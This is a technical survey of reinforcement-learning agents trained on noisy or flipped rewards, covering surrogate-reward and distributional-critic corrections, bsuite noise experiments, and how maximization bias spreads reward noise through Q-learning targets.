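Wang and colleagues trained Q-learning, SARSA, DQN, dueling DQN and the cross-entropy method (CEM) on CartPole, with episodes capped at 200 steps. Q-learning is the older method behind DQN. SARSA resembles Q-learning but uses the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. Dueling DQN is a variant of DQN whose network estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. CEM tries many random policies and samples new ones near the most successful.

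Wang and colleagues model symmetric noise with an error matrix N that swaps the reward values, so when there are two possible rewards, the noise weight ω is the flip rate. Each agent trained for 10,000 steps, and each score below is the mean of the last 30 episodes across three seeds.

| ω | Average reward per step | Q-learning | CEM | SARSA | DQN | Dueling DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 170.0 | 98.1 | 165.2 | 187.2 | 187.8 |
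| 0.3 | 0.4 | 134.9 | 28.8 | 144.4 | 173.4 | 168.6 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 56.6 | 19.2 | 12.6 | 17.2 | 11.8 |

DQN tolerated a great deal of random error. At ω = 0.3, the observed reward has a standard deviation of 0.92, more than twice its average, yet DQN still kept the pole up for 173 steps. At ω = 0.7, four of the five algorithms scored below 20. Pushing at random keeps the pole up for roughly 20 steps, and the fastest possible failure takes eight to ten, so the dueling DQN had probably learned to drop the pole.

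Averaging the rewards did not help at ω = 0.7. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on a running mean of the observed rewards, a simple form of the reward estimator from Romoff and colleagues. With this method, DQN scored 183 at ω = 0.3 but only 16 at ω = 0.7. Averaging many rewards removes the random part of the error, but the mean is still about −0.4.

The Pendulum reward is continuous, so Wang and colleagues rounded it to 17 levels. They trained DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an older algorithm related to SAC, under noise that replaces each level with one fixed wrong level with probability ω. DDPG scored −1.03 at ω = 0.1, −1.23 at 0.3 and −8.76 at 0.7. These appear to be rewards per step. A pendulum hanging straight down earns about −9.9 per step, so at ω = 0.7 DDPG did little better than a policy that leaves the pendulum hanging.

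A second Pendulum agent, NAF (normalized advantage functions, a version of DQN for continuous actions), was trained with noise that could change each reward level to any other. It scored −4.48 at an ω of only 0.1. A change in the average rewards is unlikely to explain this score, because this noise pulls all the averages towards the middle of the range but mostly keeps their order. With only three seeds, one or two failed runs could account for it.

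### Correcting the average

An agent that knows the flip rates can undo the change in the average by replacing each observed reward with a surrogate. Let r̂₊ be the surrogate it uses when it observes r₊, and r̂₋ the one it uses when it observes r₋. Wang and colleagues choose the two values so that they average to the true reward in both cases:

(1 − e₊) r̂₊ + e₊ r̂₋ = r₊

e₋ r̂₊ + (1 − e₋) r̂₋ = r₋

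Solving the two equations gives:

r̂₊ = [(1 − e₋) r₊ − e₊ r₋] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

r̂₋ = [(1 − e₊) r₋ − e₋ r₊] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

In the game above, with rewards of ±1, e₊ = 0.3 and e₋ = 0.1, the surrogates are r̂₊ = (0.9 + 0.3)/0.6 = 2 and r̂₋ = (−0.7 − 0.1)/0.6 = −1.33. The average surrogate reward is then 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1.33 = 1 when the true reward is +1, and 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1.33 = −1 when the true reward is −1.

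For more than two rewards, the same conditions become CR̂ = R, where R lists the true reward values and R̂ lists the surrogates. If C has an inverse, the solution is R̂ = C⁻¹R. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these surrogates eventually finds the best policy.

With two rewards, the surrogate equals (r̃ − b)/κ. It shifts and rescales the observed reward, which enlarges the noise and the gap between the two rewards by the same factor. The correction should therefore help most when κ is negative, or when the offset b gives the agent a reason to shorten or prolong episodes.

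A small κ also makes learning slower. An agent needs about 1/κ² times as many samples to detect a gap that is κ times as large against similar noise, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples that also grows as 1/κ², since κ is the determinant of the two-by-two confusion matrix, (1 − e₊)(1 − e₋) − e₊e₋ = 1 − e₊ − e₋. With equal flip rates, 1/κ² is 1.6 at ω = 0.1, 6.25 at ω = 0.3, 100 at ω = 0.45 and infinite at ω = 0.5. They assume that the agent can sample any state and action at will, so the bound doesn't predict how many steps DQN or PPO would need.

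At ω = 0.7 the factor is 6.25 again. If 70% of rewards are known to have the wrong sign, reversing all of them leaves only 30% wrong. CartPole scores with the known matrix were also similar at the two flip rates. DQN scored 175 at ω = 0.3 and 186 at ω = 0.7, and the dueling DQN scored 199 and 195. The hardest flip rate for a corrected agent is one half, which Wang and colleagues did not test on CartPole.

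Chen and colleagues later retested the method on a version of CartPole with a 500-step cap. They trained DQN with 50 seeds per setting, and most of the averages below have standard errors of about 25.

| ω | DQN, uncorrected | DQN, known matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 394 | 264 |
| 0.2 | 313 | 382 |
| 0.3 | 278 | 352 |
| 0.4 | 252 | 228 |

The correction helped at two noise levels and clearly hurt at one. All four flip rates are below one half, so the uncorrected reward still favours balancing the pole, and the correction did not need to fix a reversed sign.

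### PPO on five Atari games

The Atari experiments used PPO, three seeds and 50 million training steps per game. The rewards were 0 or 1 after clipping. The table compares the uncorrected agent with agents that used surrogate rewards, computed from either the true confusion matrix or one they estimated during training.

| ω | Training reward | Alien | Carnival | Phoenix | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest | Average |
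|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Uncorrected | 1,835 | 1,239 | 4,609 | 1,709 | 849 | 2,048 |
| 0.1 | Known matrix | 1,737 | 3,967 | 7,586 | 2,547 | 1,611 | 3,490 |
| 0.1 | Estimated matrix | 2,844 | 5,515 | 5,669 | 2,295 | 2,334 | 3,731 |
| 0.3 | Uncorrected | 538 | 920 | 2,600 | 1,110 | 409 | 1,115 |
| 0.3 | Known matrix | 1,669 | 4,220 | 4,172 | 1,470 | 728 | 2,452 |
| 0.3 | Estimated matrix | 1,543 | 4,094 | 2,589 | 1,591 | 262 | 2,016 |
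| 0.7 | Uncorrected | 495 | 380 | 127 | 492 | 0 | 299 |
| 0.7 | Known matrix | 1,806 | 4,089 | 4,970 | 1,448 | 493 | 2,561 |
| 0.7 | Estimated matrix | 1,618 | 4,529 | 2,792 | 1,917 | 329 | 2,237 |

In Alien, the uncorrected agent lost 71% of its score between ω = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, and little more at ω = 0.7. In Seaquest, however, the uncorrected agent scored nothing at ω = 0.7, while random play scored 68 in tests by Romoff and colleagues. At ω = 0.7, a step without points gives an average reward of 0.7 and a step with points only 0.3, so the agent gains by staying alive without scoring.

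The large benefit at ω = 0.1 probably comes from removing the offset. The flips leave 80% of the gap between the two rewards, so the uncorrected agent still gets a reasonable signal for scoring. But they also add 0.1 to the average reward on every step, which with γ = 0.99 adds up to as much as 10 in false return, ten times the reward for a real point. This may have made the agent too cautious, or given its value function a large and irrelevant quantity to learn.

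The abstract of the published paper reports that PPO improved by 84.6% at a 10% error rate and by 80.8% at 30%. Both figures compare the agent that estimated the matrix with the uncorrected agent, not with one trained on clean rewards. Wang and colleagues compute them from scores summed over the five games, so high-scoring games dominate. At ω = 0.3, Carnival accounts for 70% of the total gain, while Phoenix did not change and Seaquest got worse. The scores in the table give an improvement of about 82% at ω = 0.1, slightly less than the reported 84.6%.

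Without clean scores, we can't calculate how much of their clean performance the agents retained in the five games in the table. The appendix plots training curves for seven Atari games, but according to a footnote, Wang and colleagues removed the clean-reward curves from every game except Pong to make the plots easier to read.

Some scores also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version reports gains of 67.5% and 46.7%, both with the known matrix. It gives the corrected agent's score in Carnival at ω = 0.3 as 966, compared with 4,220 in the published version. In Seaquest at the same noise level, it lists 728 for the uncorrected agent and 409 for the corrected one, and the published version swaps these scores. The general pattern is probably sound because the differences at ω = 0.7 are so large, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

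The known-matrix averages support the idea that rewards with mirrored flip rates carry equal information. The averages are 2,452 at ω = 0.3 and 2,561 at ω = 0.7, and in the earlier version they are 3,423 at ω = 0.1 and 3,429 at ω = 0.9. The results for unequal flip rates fit the theory less well. Learning should be easier with e₋ = 0.1 and e₊ = 0.3, where κ is 0.6, than with both rates at 0.3, where κ is 0.4. But in the earlier version, Wang and colleagues report an average of 927 with the unequal rates and 1,731 with both rates at 0.3.

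### Estimating the matrix when most rewards are wrong

The flip rates are usually unknown in practice, so Wang and colleagues estimate them by majority vote. For each combination of state and action, the agent collects the observed rewards and treats the most frequent value as the true reward. It then counts how often the observed rewards differ from that value, and these frequencies form the estimated confusion matrix.

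The vote works if most observed rewards are correct. In CartPole at ω = 0.7, however, 70% of the observed rewards in every state are −1, so the agent would conclude that the true reward is −1 and the flip rate is 0.3. The surrogates would then satisfy:

0.7 r̂₋ + 0.3 r̂₊ = −1

The left side is the average reward the agent would receive, so the correction would change the reward per step from −0.4 to −1 and give the agent an even stronger reason to drop the pole.

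A task with a true reward of +1 and a flip rate of 0.7 yields the same distribution of observed rewards as one with a true reward of −1 and a flip rate of 0.3. Any estimator therefore needs information beyond the rewards to distinguish them.

Yet Wang and colleagues report that DQN with an estimated matrix scored 189 at ω = 0.7, about as well as with the true matrix. They also plot estimated flip rates that converge to the correct values for rates up to 0.9. The experiments must have used information that the paper doesn't describe, such as the fact that CartPole's true reward is positive or that most of the observed rewards were wrong. The estimated-matrix entries for Pendulum at ω = 0.7 are blank in the results table.

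In Atari games, the agent almost never sees the same screen twice, so it cannot collect many rewards for one state. Wang and colleagues treat 32 adjacent frames as a single state, keep the rewards of the latest 1,000 such states, and update the estimate every 100 steps. But points are rare, so nearly all 32 frames have a true reward of 0, and the vote will usually return 0 even if the agent scored in one of them. The agent therefore has very few examples for estimating how often the noise hides a real point.

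The later paper *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* proposes another way to learn from unreliable rewards, called Peer PL, and proves that it recovers the best policy, just as it would with clean rewards.

### Confusion matrices for continuous rewards

A confusion matrix requires a fixed list of possible rewards, but the reward of a running robot can take any value in a range. Chen and colleagues extend the idea with a generalised confusion matrix. They divide the range into n equal intervals of width ℓ and number them from 0. When the true reward r falls in interval y, the noise draws a new interval ỹ using the probabilities in row y of the matrix, then moves the reward by the same number of intervals:

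r̃ = r + ℓ(ỹ − y)

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 6 and are divided into six intervals of width 1, numbered from 0. A reward of 2.3 falls in interval 2. If the noise draws interval 5, the agent observes 5.3. The noise changes the interval but keeps the reward's offset of 0.3 from the start of the interval.

Chen and colleagues also redefine ω as the share of rewards that the noise moves to a different interval. With many intervals, the agent can tolerate a larger share of wrong rewards than with two. If all wrong intervals are equally likely, the average observed reward still rises with the true reward, but the slope is:

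slope = 1 − ωn/(n − 1)

For two intervals, the slope is 1 − 2ω, which reaches zero at ω = 0.5, as before. It reaches zero at ω = 0.83 for six intervals and at ω = 0.94 for sixteen. At ω = 0.7, the sign of a two-valued reward is reversed, while a reward with sixteen intervals keeps a quarter of its slope.

The distributional reward critic (DRC), the correction method of Chen and colleagues, uses a neural network that takes the state, the action and the next state, and predicts how likely the observed reward is to fall in each interval. The method takes the most likely interval ŷ as the true one and moves the observed reward back:

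r̂ = r̃ + ℓ(ŷ − ỹ)

In the example, the network learns that this situation usually produces a reward in interval 2, so the agent corrects 5.3 to 5.3 + (2 − 5) = 2.3, which is the true reward. This correction removes the error completely whenever the network predicts the right interval, whereas a surrogate reward is right only on average. The network can generalise between similar states, so the agent does not have to visit the same state many times.

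A standard classification loss treats all wrong answers as equally bad, so early in training, when nearly all rewards are low, the network tends to assign rare high rewards to the most common low interval. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by a weight of 1 + |ŷ − ỹ|/(n − 1), which makes distant mistakes count up to twice as much. On HalfCheetah, this raised DRC's average score from 852 to 2,127.

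DRC needs the reward range and the number of intervals in advance. A second version, the general distributional reward critic (GDRC), estimates both. To estimate the number of intervals, it trains several networks with different numbers and compares their losses. The loss rises as the number approaches the true n and then levels off, which indicates the right number. GDRC takes the reward range from the observed rewards of the latest 20 rounds of training, ignoring the top and bottom 1%. When it used all past rewards instead, its score on HalfCheetah with clean rewards fell from 2,698 to 1,668, because old low rewards kept the estimated range from moving up as the robot improved.

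### PPO in 48 MuJoCo settings

Chen and colleagues tested these methods with PPO on the robots from their Gaussian experiments. They trained 50 seeds for two million steps in each of 48 settings, which combined four tasks, three interval counts (6, 10 and 16) and four noise levels. The table averages the scores over the three interval counts.

| Task | Method | Clean | ω = 0.1 | ω = 0.3 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 0.7 |
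|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 2,123 | 2,724 | 2,563 | 2,015 | 1,451 |
| Hopper | GDRC | 2,754 | 2,770 | 2,729 | 2,713 | 2,360 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 2,621 | 2,483 | 1,723 | 868 | 56 |
| HalfCheetah | GDRC | 2,698 | 2,536 | 2,522 | 2,383 | 1,404 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 2,222 | 2,041 | 1,934 | 1,402 | 979 |
| Walker2d | GDRC | 2,129 | 2,186 | 2,145 | 2,124 | 1,619 |
| Reacher | PPO | −4.9 | −17.1 | −30.8 | −47.7 | −71.9 |
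| Reacher | GDRC | −4.9 | −8.6 | −12.2 | −18.2 | −34.7 |

Uncorrected PPO coped well with 10% wrong rewards on every robot except Reacher. As the noise increased, its performance on HalfCheetah declined steadily. It kept about 39% of its improvement over random actions at ω = 0.5 and 11% at ω = 0.7. The random-action score used for these percentages comes from Romoff and colleagues. On Reacher, PPO did worse than random actions at ω = 0.5 and above.

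Hopper and Walker2d look more robust, perhaps partly because the tasks reward survival. Both robots earn 1 per step just for staying upright, or 1,000 over a full episode, so the Walker2d score of 979 at ω = 0.7 could come from agents that stand still or shuffle. HalfCheetah and Reacher have no such reward.

GDRC lost almost no performance up to ω = 0.5 on the first three robots. In 44 of the 48 settings, it beat both plain PPO and the reward estimator or came within 5% of the better one. The estimator did about as well as plain PPO on average, which is expected because it predicts the mean of the observed reward and therefore keeps its bias. A training run took 34 minutes with GDRC and 26 with PPO.

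The number of intervals mattered most at ω = 0.7. On HalfCheetah, GDRC scored 2,054 with sixteen intervals, 1,618 with ten and 540 with six. Even though DRC is given the interval boundaries, its score fell from 2,250 with sixteen to −3 with six. Both methods assume that the true interval is the most common one in the observed rewards. At ω = 0.7, the true interval keeps 30% of the probability and the wrong ones share the other 70%. Chen and colleagues note that these shares are less even when there are few intervals. With only five wrong intervals, one of them can easily get more than 30%, and the network then learns that interval instead of the true one.

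Surrogate rewards did surprisingly badly on some robots, even with the true matrix. On HalfCheetah at ω = 0.5 with six intervals, PPO scored 291 with surrogate rewards and 821 without correction. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons: the surrogate depends only on the observed reward, so it cannot use the state and action to reduce noise, and they left the method's scaling setting at 1 on these tasks. Inverting the matrix also enlarges the rewards. If errors are spread evenly, the slope in this setting is 0.4, so the surrogates are 2.5 times as far apart as the true rewards and their variance is about 6 times as large.

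The 1/det(C)² bound would suggest that far more samples are needed here. For an evenly spread matrix with n intervals, the determinant is the slope raised to the power n − 1. With a slope of 0.4 and six intervals, the determinant is about 0.01, so the bound allows for nearly 10,000 times as many samples. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how many samples are actually needed when there are more than two reward values.

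GDRC's advantage depends on the type of noise. The experimenters moved rewards by whole intervals, which is the kind of error GDRC can reverse. Under the Gaussian noise they also tested, GDRC averaged 2,799 on HalfCheetah and plain PPO averaged 2,736, a negligible difference.

How the wrong rewards are distributed can matter as much as how many there are. Chen and colleagues also trained DDPG on Pendulum with 17 intervals and ω = 0.7, and it scored −323 over a 200-step episode. At the same ω, Wang and colleagues' DDPG agent scored −8.76 per step, or about −1,750 over an episode of that length. Chen and colleagues scattered the errors over all the wrong intervals, which kept the true one relatively common, while Wang and colleagues sent 70% of the rewards in each interval to a single wrong one.

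## Graded noise in small diagnostic tasks such as bsuite

The robot and Atari tasks are so complicated that it is hard to tell whether an agent failed because it learned badly or because the rewards contained too little information. In a very small task, one can calculate how much data any agent would need. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, the best-known collection of such tasks, which is designed to test abilities such as exploration, memory and tolerance of noise separately. In 2019, a full evaluation of DQN on bsuite cost less than $6 in cloud computing.

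### The noise experiment

The noise experiment starts from five basic tasks:

| Task | What the agent does | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Picks one of 11 options, called arms, once per episode | A fixed value for each arm: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 |
| MNIST | Names the handwritten digit in an image, once per episode | +1 if right, −1 if wrong |
| Catch | Moves along the bottom of a 10 × 5 grid to catch a falling block | Depends on whether it catches the block |
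| CartPole | Balances a pole on a cart | +1 per step |
| Mountain Car | Rocks an underpowered car up a hill | −1 per step until it reaches the top |

Osband and colleagues repeat each task with Gaussian noise added to the rewards, at σ = 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. They run four seeds per noise level, for 10,000 episodes each. Four seeds are too few to detect small differences.

The score depends on regret, the reward an agent misses by not following the best policy:

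score = 1 − (agent's average regret) / (average regret of random play)

Random play scores 0, and an agent that played perfectly from the first episode would score 1. This scale resembles the retained score, but it compares the agent with perfect play instead of with the same agent trained on clean rewards. Finding how much the noise lowered an agent's score therefore requires comparing its scores on the noisy and basic tasks. The score is averaged over the whole run, so an agent that learns the best policy late also loses points.

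The regret almost certainly counts true reward, without the added noise. According to DeepMind's code repository, *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite)*, the software logs results from within each environment, whatever agent is running. A bsuite training log in *Efficient Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also has a separate column for "denoised" return. Including the noise would matter mainly at the highest noise level. It would typically shift the average regret over 10,000 bandit episodes by 0.1 at σ = 10, a fifth of random play's average of 0.5, but by only 0.01 at σ = 1.

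### How many pulls the bandit needs

In the bandit, the best arm pays 1 and the second-best pays 0.9. Suppose an agent pulls each of them n times and compares the average rewards. Each average has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between them has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For this to shrink to the true gap of 0.1, the agent needs:

n = 2σ² / 0.1² = 200σ² pulls of each arm

Worse arms need fewer pulls because their gaps are larger. An arm with a mean reward of 0.5 has five times the gap of the arm with a mean reward of 0.9, so it needs one twenty-fifth as many pulls. All 11 arms together need about 510σ² pulls, or slightly more at low noise because the agent still has to try every arm at least once.

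| σ | Pulls of each of the top two arms | Pulls of all arms together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | about 13 |
| 0.3 | 18 | about 50 |
| 1 | 200 | about 510 |
| 3 | 1,800 | about 4,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | about 51,000 |

A run has only 10,000 episodes of one pull each. Finding the best arm takes nearly half the run at σ = 3, and at σ = 10 the run is too short to separate even the top two arms. An agent that stopped at one standard error would still choose the wrong one of those two arms 16% of the time. Two standard errors would reduce this to about 2% but take four times as many pulls.

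An agent can score well without finding the best arm, since always pulling the second-best arm gives a regret of 0.1 per episode and a score of 0.8. But at σ = 10, the rewards are too noisy even for a rough ranking. If an agent spends the first 5,000 episodes pulling all arms equally often, each arm's average has a standard error of about 0.47, nearly half the range between the best and worst arms. If it then stays with the arm that has the highest average, that arm gives a reward of roughly 0.8 on average, and the agent's score for the whole run is about 0.3. A cleverer strategy could do better, but none could come close to 1, so a low score at this noise level is a poor measure of the agent's quality.

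### The same σ on other tasks

The noise is far less of an obstacle in MNIST. The rewards of +1 and −1 are the same size as the best bandit arm's reward of 1, but a right answer earns 2 more than a wrong one, while the top two arms differ by only 0.1. At σ = 10, the same formula gives 2 × 10² / 2² = 50 trials for each answer. With ten digits and ten possible answers, an agent that could already recognise the digits would need 5,000 episodes, half of the run.

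The gap is larger still in Mountain Car. The bsuite version ends an episode after 1,000 steps, according to AIcrowd's *iitm rl final project*, a course contest that used bsuite's noisy tasks. A car that never reaches the top earns −1,000, while one that gets there in 200 steps earns −200. At σ = 10, the noise in the difference between two such episodes has a standard deviation of about 350, so comparing their total rewards usually shows which was better. It is much harder to learn which of the hundreds of pushes helped, and DQN learns from individual steps, where the noise is ten times as large as the reward.

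For an agent that plays well, the noise-to-reward ratio at σ = 10 is about 10 in all three tasks. The number of episodes an agent needs still differs greatly between tasks, because it also depends on how much better the best choice is than the alternatives.

### Results for DQN and other agents

Osband and colleagues compared DQN with Bootstrapped DQN and a recurrent actor-critic. Bootstrapped DQN trains several Q-networks on different random samples of the data and follows one of them in each episode, which leads it to try actions whose value is still uncertain. The recurrent actor-critic resembles A2C, but its network has memory.

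DQN did well on the basic tasks and quite well on the noisy ones. Bootstrapped DQN performed almost identically except in exploration, where it was much better. The recurrent actor-critic usually did worse than both, except on memory tasks. It was also weaker on the basic tasks, so its lower noise score does not show that noise harmed it more. The paper describes these results in words and charts of overall scores but gives no numbers for each noise level, so readers cannot tell at which σ any of the agents began to fail.

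DQN's noise score also depended on its optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the network's weights. DQN did better in every category with Adam or RMSProp, which adapt the step size for each weight, than with plain gradient descent.

Later comparisons also mostly report overall scores. In *Langevin DQN*, Dwaracherla and Van Roy (2020) added random noise to DQN's weight updates to make it explore. Their agent did at least as well as DQN in every category except reward scale, so the noise in its updates apparently did not make it less tolerant of reward noise.

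In *Automatic tuning of hyper-parameters of reinforcement learning algorithms using Bayesian optimization*, Barsce, Palombarini and Martínez (2021) tuned DQN's settings, such as learning rate and discount factor, separately for each task. Their tuning method clearly beat random search and a simpler version of itself on noisy Mountain Car. But it had a similar advantage on Mountain Car without noise, which suggests the better settings helped with the task in general. On the other noisy tasks, all three methods did about equally well.

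Two agents with the same name can also get very different scores. ICLR Blogposts' *bsuite applications* reports that bsuite's own DQN did much better than Stable-Baselines3's on a reduced set of the tasks. In a related test, Stable-Baselines3's default settings did badly because they make DQN collect 10,000 steps before it starts learning. A bandit run lasts 10,000 steps, so an agent with these settings would act at random throughout and score about 0 at every noise level, even with no noise.

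### What a single noise score hides

The noise score for each task is the average over all five noise levels. An agent that scores 1 at the three lowest levels, 0.5 at σ = 3 and 0 at σ = 10 averages 0.7. An agent that scores 0.7 at every level gets the same average, although it has a problem even when there is hardly any noise. The highest possible average also varies between tasks. In the bandit, an agent with perfect scores at the four lower levels and 0.3 at σ = 10 would average 0.86.

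bsuite then averages the tasks into one noise score. This may include tasks outside the noise experiment, because Osband and colleagues also list stochasticity as an issue in stochastic deep sea and in two "umbrella" tasks. In an umbrella task, the agent sees a weather forecast and decides whether to take an umbrella. It then passes through a chain of states with random rewards of +1 or −1 that it cannot influence, and at the end it receives +1 if its decision was right and −1 if it was wrong.

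The longest chain has about 100 steps. Its random rewards add up to noise with a standard deviation of 10, while the decision changes the return by 2. As in MNIST, the agent needs about 50 trials of each choice, here under each of the two forecasts, or 200 episodes in total. Osband and colleagues allow 1,000 episodes, so an agent that fails has probably not worked out which rewards depend on its decision.

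The MNIST scores may be unreliable for another reason. Barsce and colleagues found that the best DQN agents identified only about 20% of the digits, with or without noise, where guessing would give 10%. The DQN code included in bsuite 0.3.5 did no better, even though Osband and colleagues had reported much higher scores. Barsce and colleagues concluded that the task itself was not working correctly and left it out. Including it would have lowered an agent's noise score for reasons unrelated to noise.

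### The reward-scale experiment

A companion experiment multiplies every reward in the five basic tasks by a constant λ. This leaves the best policy and the amount of information in the rewards unchanged, but changes the size of the numbers the network has to predict.

Sources disagree about the values of λ. The bsuite paper lists 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Barsce and colleagues give 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, which matches the list of noise levels and is probably a copying error. Dwaracherla and Van Roy report a range from 0.001 to 1,000. They built their experiments on the bsuite code, so this is probably the range in the released software.

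Langevin DQN did worse than DQN only in the scale category. Dwaracherla and Van Roy explain that they used the same amount of update noise at every reward scale, which cannot suit both very small and very large rewards. Normalising the rewards can reduce such problems. In *bsuite applications*, it improved DQN's scale score without a large loss in any other category.

The scale experiment can help explain a failure in the noise experiment. At σ = 10, the agent regularly receives rewards of +10 or −10, which may be too large for a learning rate chosen for rewards around 1. If the agent also fails with clean rewards multiplied by 10, it probably has this problem, and normalisation might fix it. If the agent succeeds with the larger clean rewards, randomness is the more likely cause of its failure, and dividing the rewards by 10 would not help because it would shrink the true reward along with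 the noise.

### Stochastic deep sea

Deep sea tests exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and at each step moves down one row and either left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, but an agent that moves right every time receives a reward of 1 in the bottom right corner. An agent that moves at random makes all N correct choices only once in 2^N episodes on average.

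The stochastic version adds two kinds of randomness. Each move to the right fails with probability 1/N, so even an agent that plays perfectly reaches the treasure only about 37% of the time. According to *EUBRL* (2025), which tests a new exploration method on this version, noise with σ = 1 also affects the reward in both bottom corners. As a result, the agent sees a reward above 1 on 16% of its visits to the left corner, which gives no reward in Osband and colleagues' basic version, and a negative reward equally often in the right corner.

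Once the agent has found the treasure, this noise is easy to average out. After eight visits to each corner, the corners' average rewards differ by two standard errors. Reaching the treasure often enough is harder. Random moves reach it only three or four times in 10,000 episodes on a 10 × 10 grid, and about once in three million on a 20 × 20 grid. Barsce and colleagues' tuned DQN agents solved only the smallest grid. They failed on the larger grids mostly because of poor exploration, so those failures should not count as evidence that DQN cannot tolerate noise of σ = 1.

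The stochastic version adds failed moves and reward noise together, so even for an agent that explores well, a lower score than on the basic version would not show how much of the drop came from reward noise.

Recent work has mostly used bsuite's deep sea task as an exploration test, without the graded noise experiment. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), for example, uses a version with no reward noise and no penalty for moving right.

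### A bandit with one noisy arm

*Follow the Winners* (2026) tests graded noise at far higher levels than bsuite does. It uses a two-armed bandit in which one arm gives an average reward of 10 with σ = 0.5, and the other gives an average of 0 with a σ that rises from 0.5 to 32,768. A learner that maximises average reward settled on the better arm at every noise level. A risk-seeking learner switched to the worse arm once that arm's noise was high enough, because it produced the largest single rewards.

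The first learner may do better than the bsuite calculation suggests because it can find the better arm without measuring the noisy arm's average. At the highest noise level, measuring that average to within 10 would take more than ten million pulls. If the noisy arm gives a large negative reward early on, the agent stops pulling it, and if it gives a large positive one, the agent keeps pulling until a bad result arrives. Either way, the agent can end up on the quiet arm, which happens to be the better one here. This shortcut isn't available in bsuite, where all the arms are equally noisy.

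## How reward noise passes through bootstrapped value targets

In a bandit, a noisy reward affects only the agent's estimate for one arm, but in longer tasks bootstrapped targets can carry the error back to the estimates for earlier states. Agents favour actions with high estimates, and some estimates are high only because noise happened to raise them, so zero-mean noise in the rewards can become an upward bias in the values.

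### From one reward to a value estimate

Q-learning, the method behind DQN, moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards each new target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r̃ + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose the step size α is 0.1 and a state has four equally good actions, all correctly estimated at 0. If noise adds 2 to the reward for one of them, its estimate rises to 0.2. Each later update of that action removes a tenth of the remaining error, so about half is left after seven updates. While the error lasts, the maximum in this state is too high. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.2 makes the target for the preceding state 0.198 too high.

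If the noise had subtracted 2 instead, the action's estimate would have fallen to −0.2. The maximum would still be 0 because the other three estimates are 0, so the preceding state's target would not change. Taking the maximum therefore passes positive errors back to earlier states but filters out most negative ones.

The size of the effect depends on how much noise each estimate holds at any time. If ψ₀ is the noise in the latest reward for an action, ψ₁ the noise in the one before and so on, the error in the estimate is:

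error = α [ψ₀ + (1 − α) ψ₁ + (1 − α)² ψ₂ + …]

The draws are independent, so their variances add:

variance = α² σ² [1 + (1 − α)² + (1 − α)⁴ + …] = α² σ² / [1 − (1 − α)²] = α / (2 − α) · σ²

With a constant step size, this variance never falls to zero, however long the agent trains. At α = 0.1 and σ = 1 it is 0.053, which gives a standard deviation of 0.23.

### How the maximum creates a bias

The largest of four independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.03. If the value estimates for four equally good actions have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.23, their maximum is too high by 1.03 × 0.23, or about 0.24, on average. With two actions the bias is 0.13, and with the 18 actions of a full Atari joystick it is 0.42.

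The target for the preceding state includes this bias multiplied by γ. If that state also has four equally good actions, its own maximum adds another 0.24, and so on back along the path. Writing c for the bias of a single maximum, the total is:

γc + γ²c + γ³c + … = γc / (1 − γ)

With c = 0.24 and γ = 0.99, the bias is about 23. An agent that earns a true reward of 1 at every step forever has a true value of 100, so its estimates would be almost a quarter too high. In a game where the agent rarely scores, the bias could be many times larger than the true value.

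The calculation assumes that every action gets frequent updates with fresh noise, that errors are normally distributed and independent between actions, and that the path never ends. It also ignores random fluctuations in the next state's value, which would add noise. The result depends most on the assumption that all actions are equally good in every state. With two actions, a true gap of 0.5 between them reduces the bias from 0.13 to less than 0.01, because noise rarely makes the worse action look better. Real tasks will usually produce a figure well below 23.

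A smaller step size also reduces the bias. At α = 0.01 the bias is 0.07 per maximum and totals about 7, but the agent needs about ten times as many updates to learn.

Maximization bias mainly affects DQN and SAC, where it adds to the difficulty of learning from noisy rewards. A2C and PPO take no maximum in their targets, so this bias does not explain why they failed under Gaussian noise in Romoff and colleagues' experiments.

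### When the bias changes the agent's choices

If every value were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose the same actions. The damage comes from differences in the bias. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when these differences become large enough to mislead Q-learning. They studied errors made by the function approximator, such as a neural network, instead of errors in the reward, but the maximum treats both in the same way. For n equally good actions with errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, they found a bias of:

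c = ε (n − 1) / (n + 1)

A uniform error with a standard deviation of 0.23 has ε = 0.40, so for four actions c is again 0.24.

They then considered a task in which the agent receives a reward of 1 at a goal and nothing before it. The correct value falls by a factor of γ with each step away from the goal, and these differences guide the agent there. But each step away also adds another maximum, and so more bias. If the bias grows faster than discounting reduces the value, distant states look better than near ones. With the full bias at every step, Thrun and Schwartz expect Q-learning to fail when:

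γ > 1 / (1 + c)

For c = 0.24, the limit is γ = 0.81. At γ = 0.99, the largest tolerable c is about 0.01. Reward noise with σ of only 0.04 would produce that value in the four-action example. This is a worst case, but a high discount factor makes the problem harder because the values of neighbouring states are closer together. At γ = 0.99 they differ by only 1%, so a small bias can reverse their order.

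In their experiments, a simulated robot with five actions had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. With the best of several function approximators, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. One of the weaker approximators often overestimated values by more than 10, although the largest possible reward was 1.

### Double Q-learning

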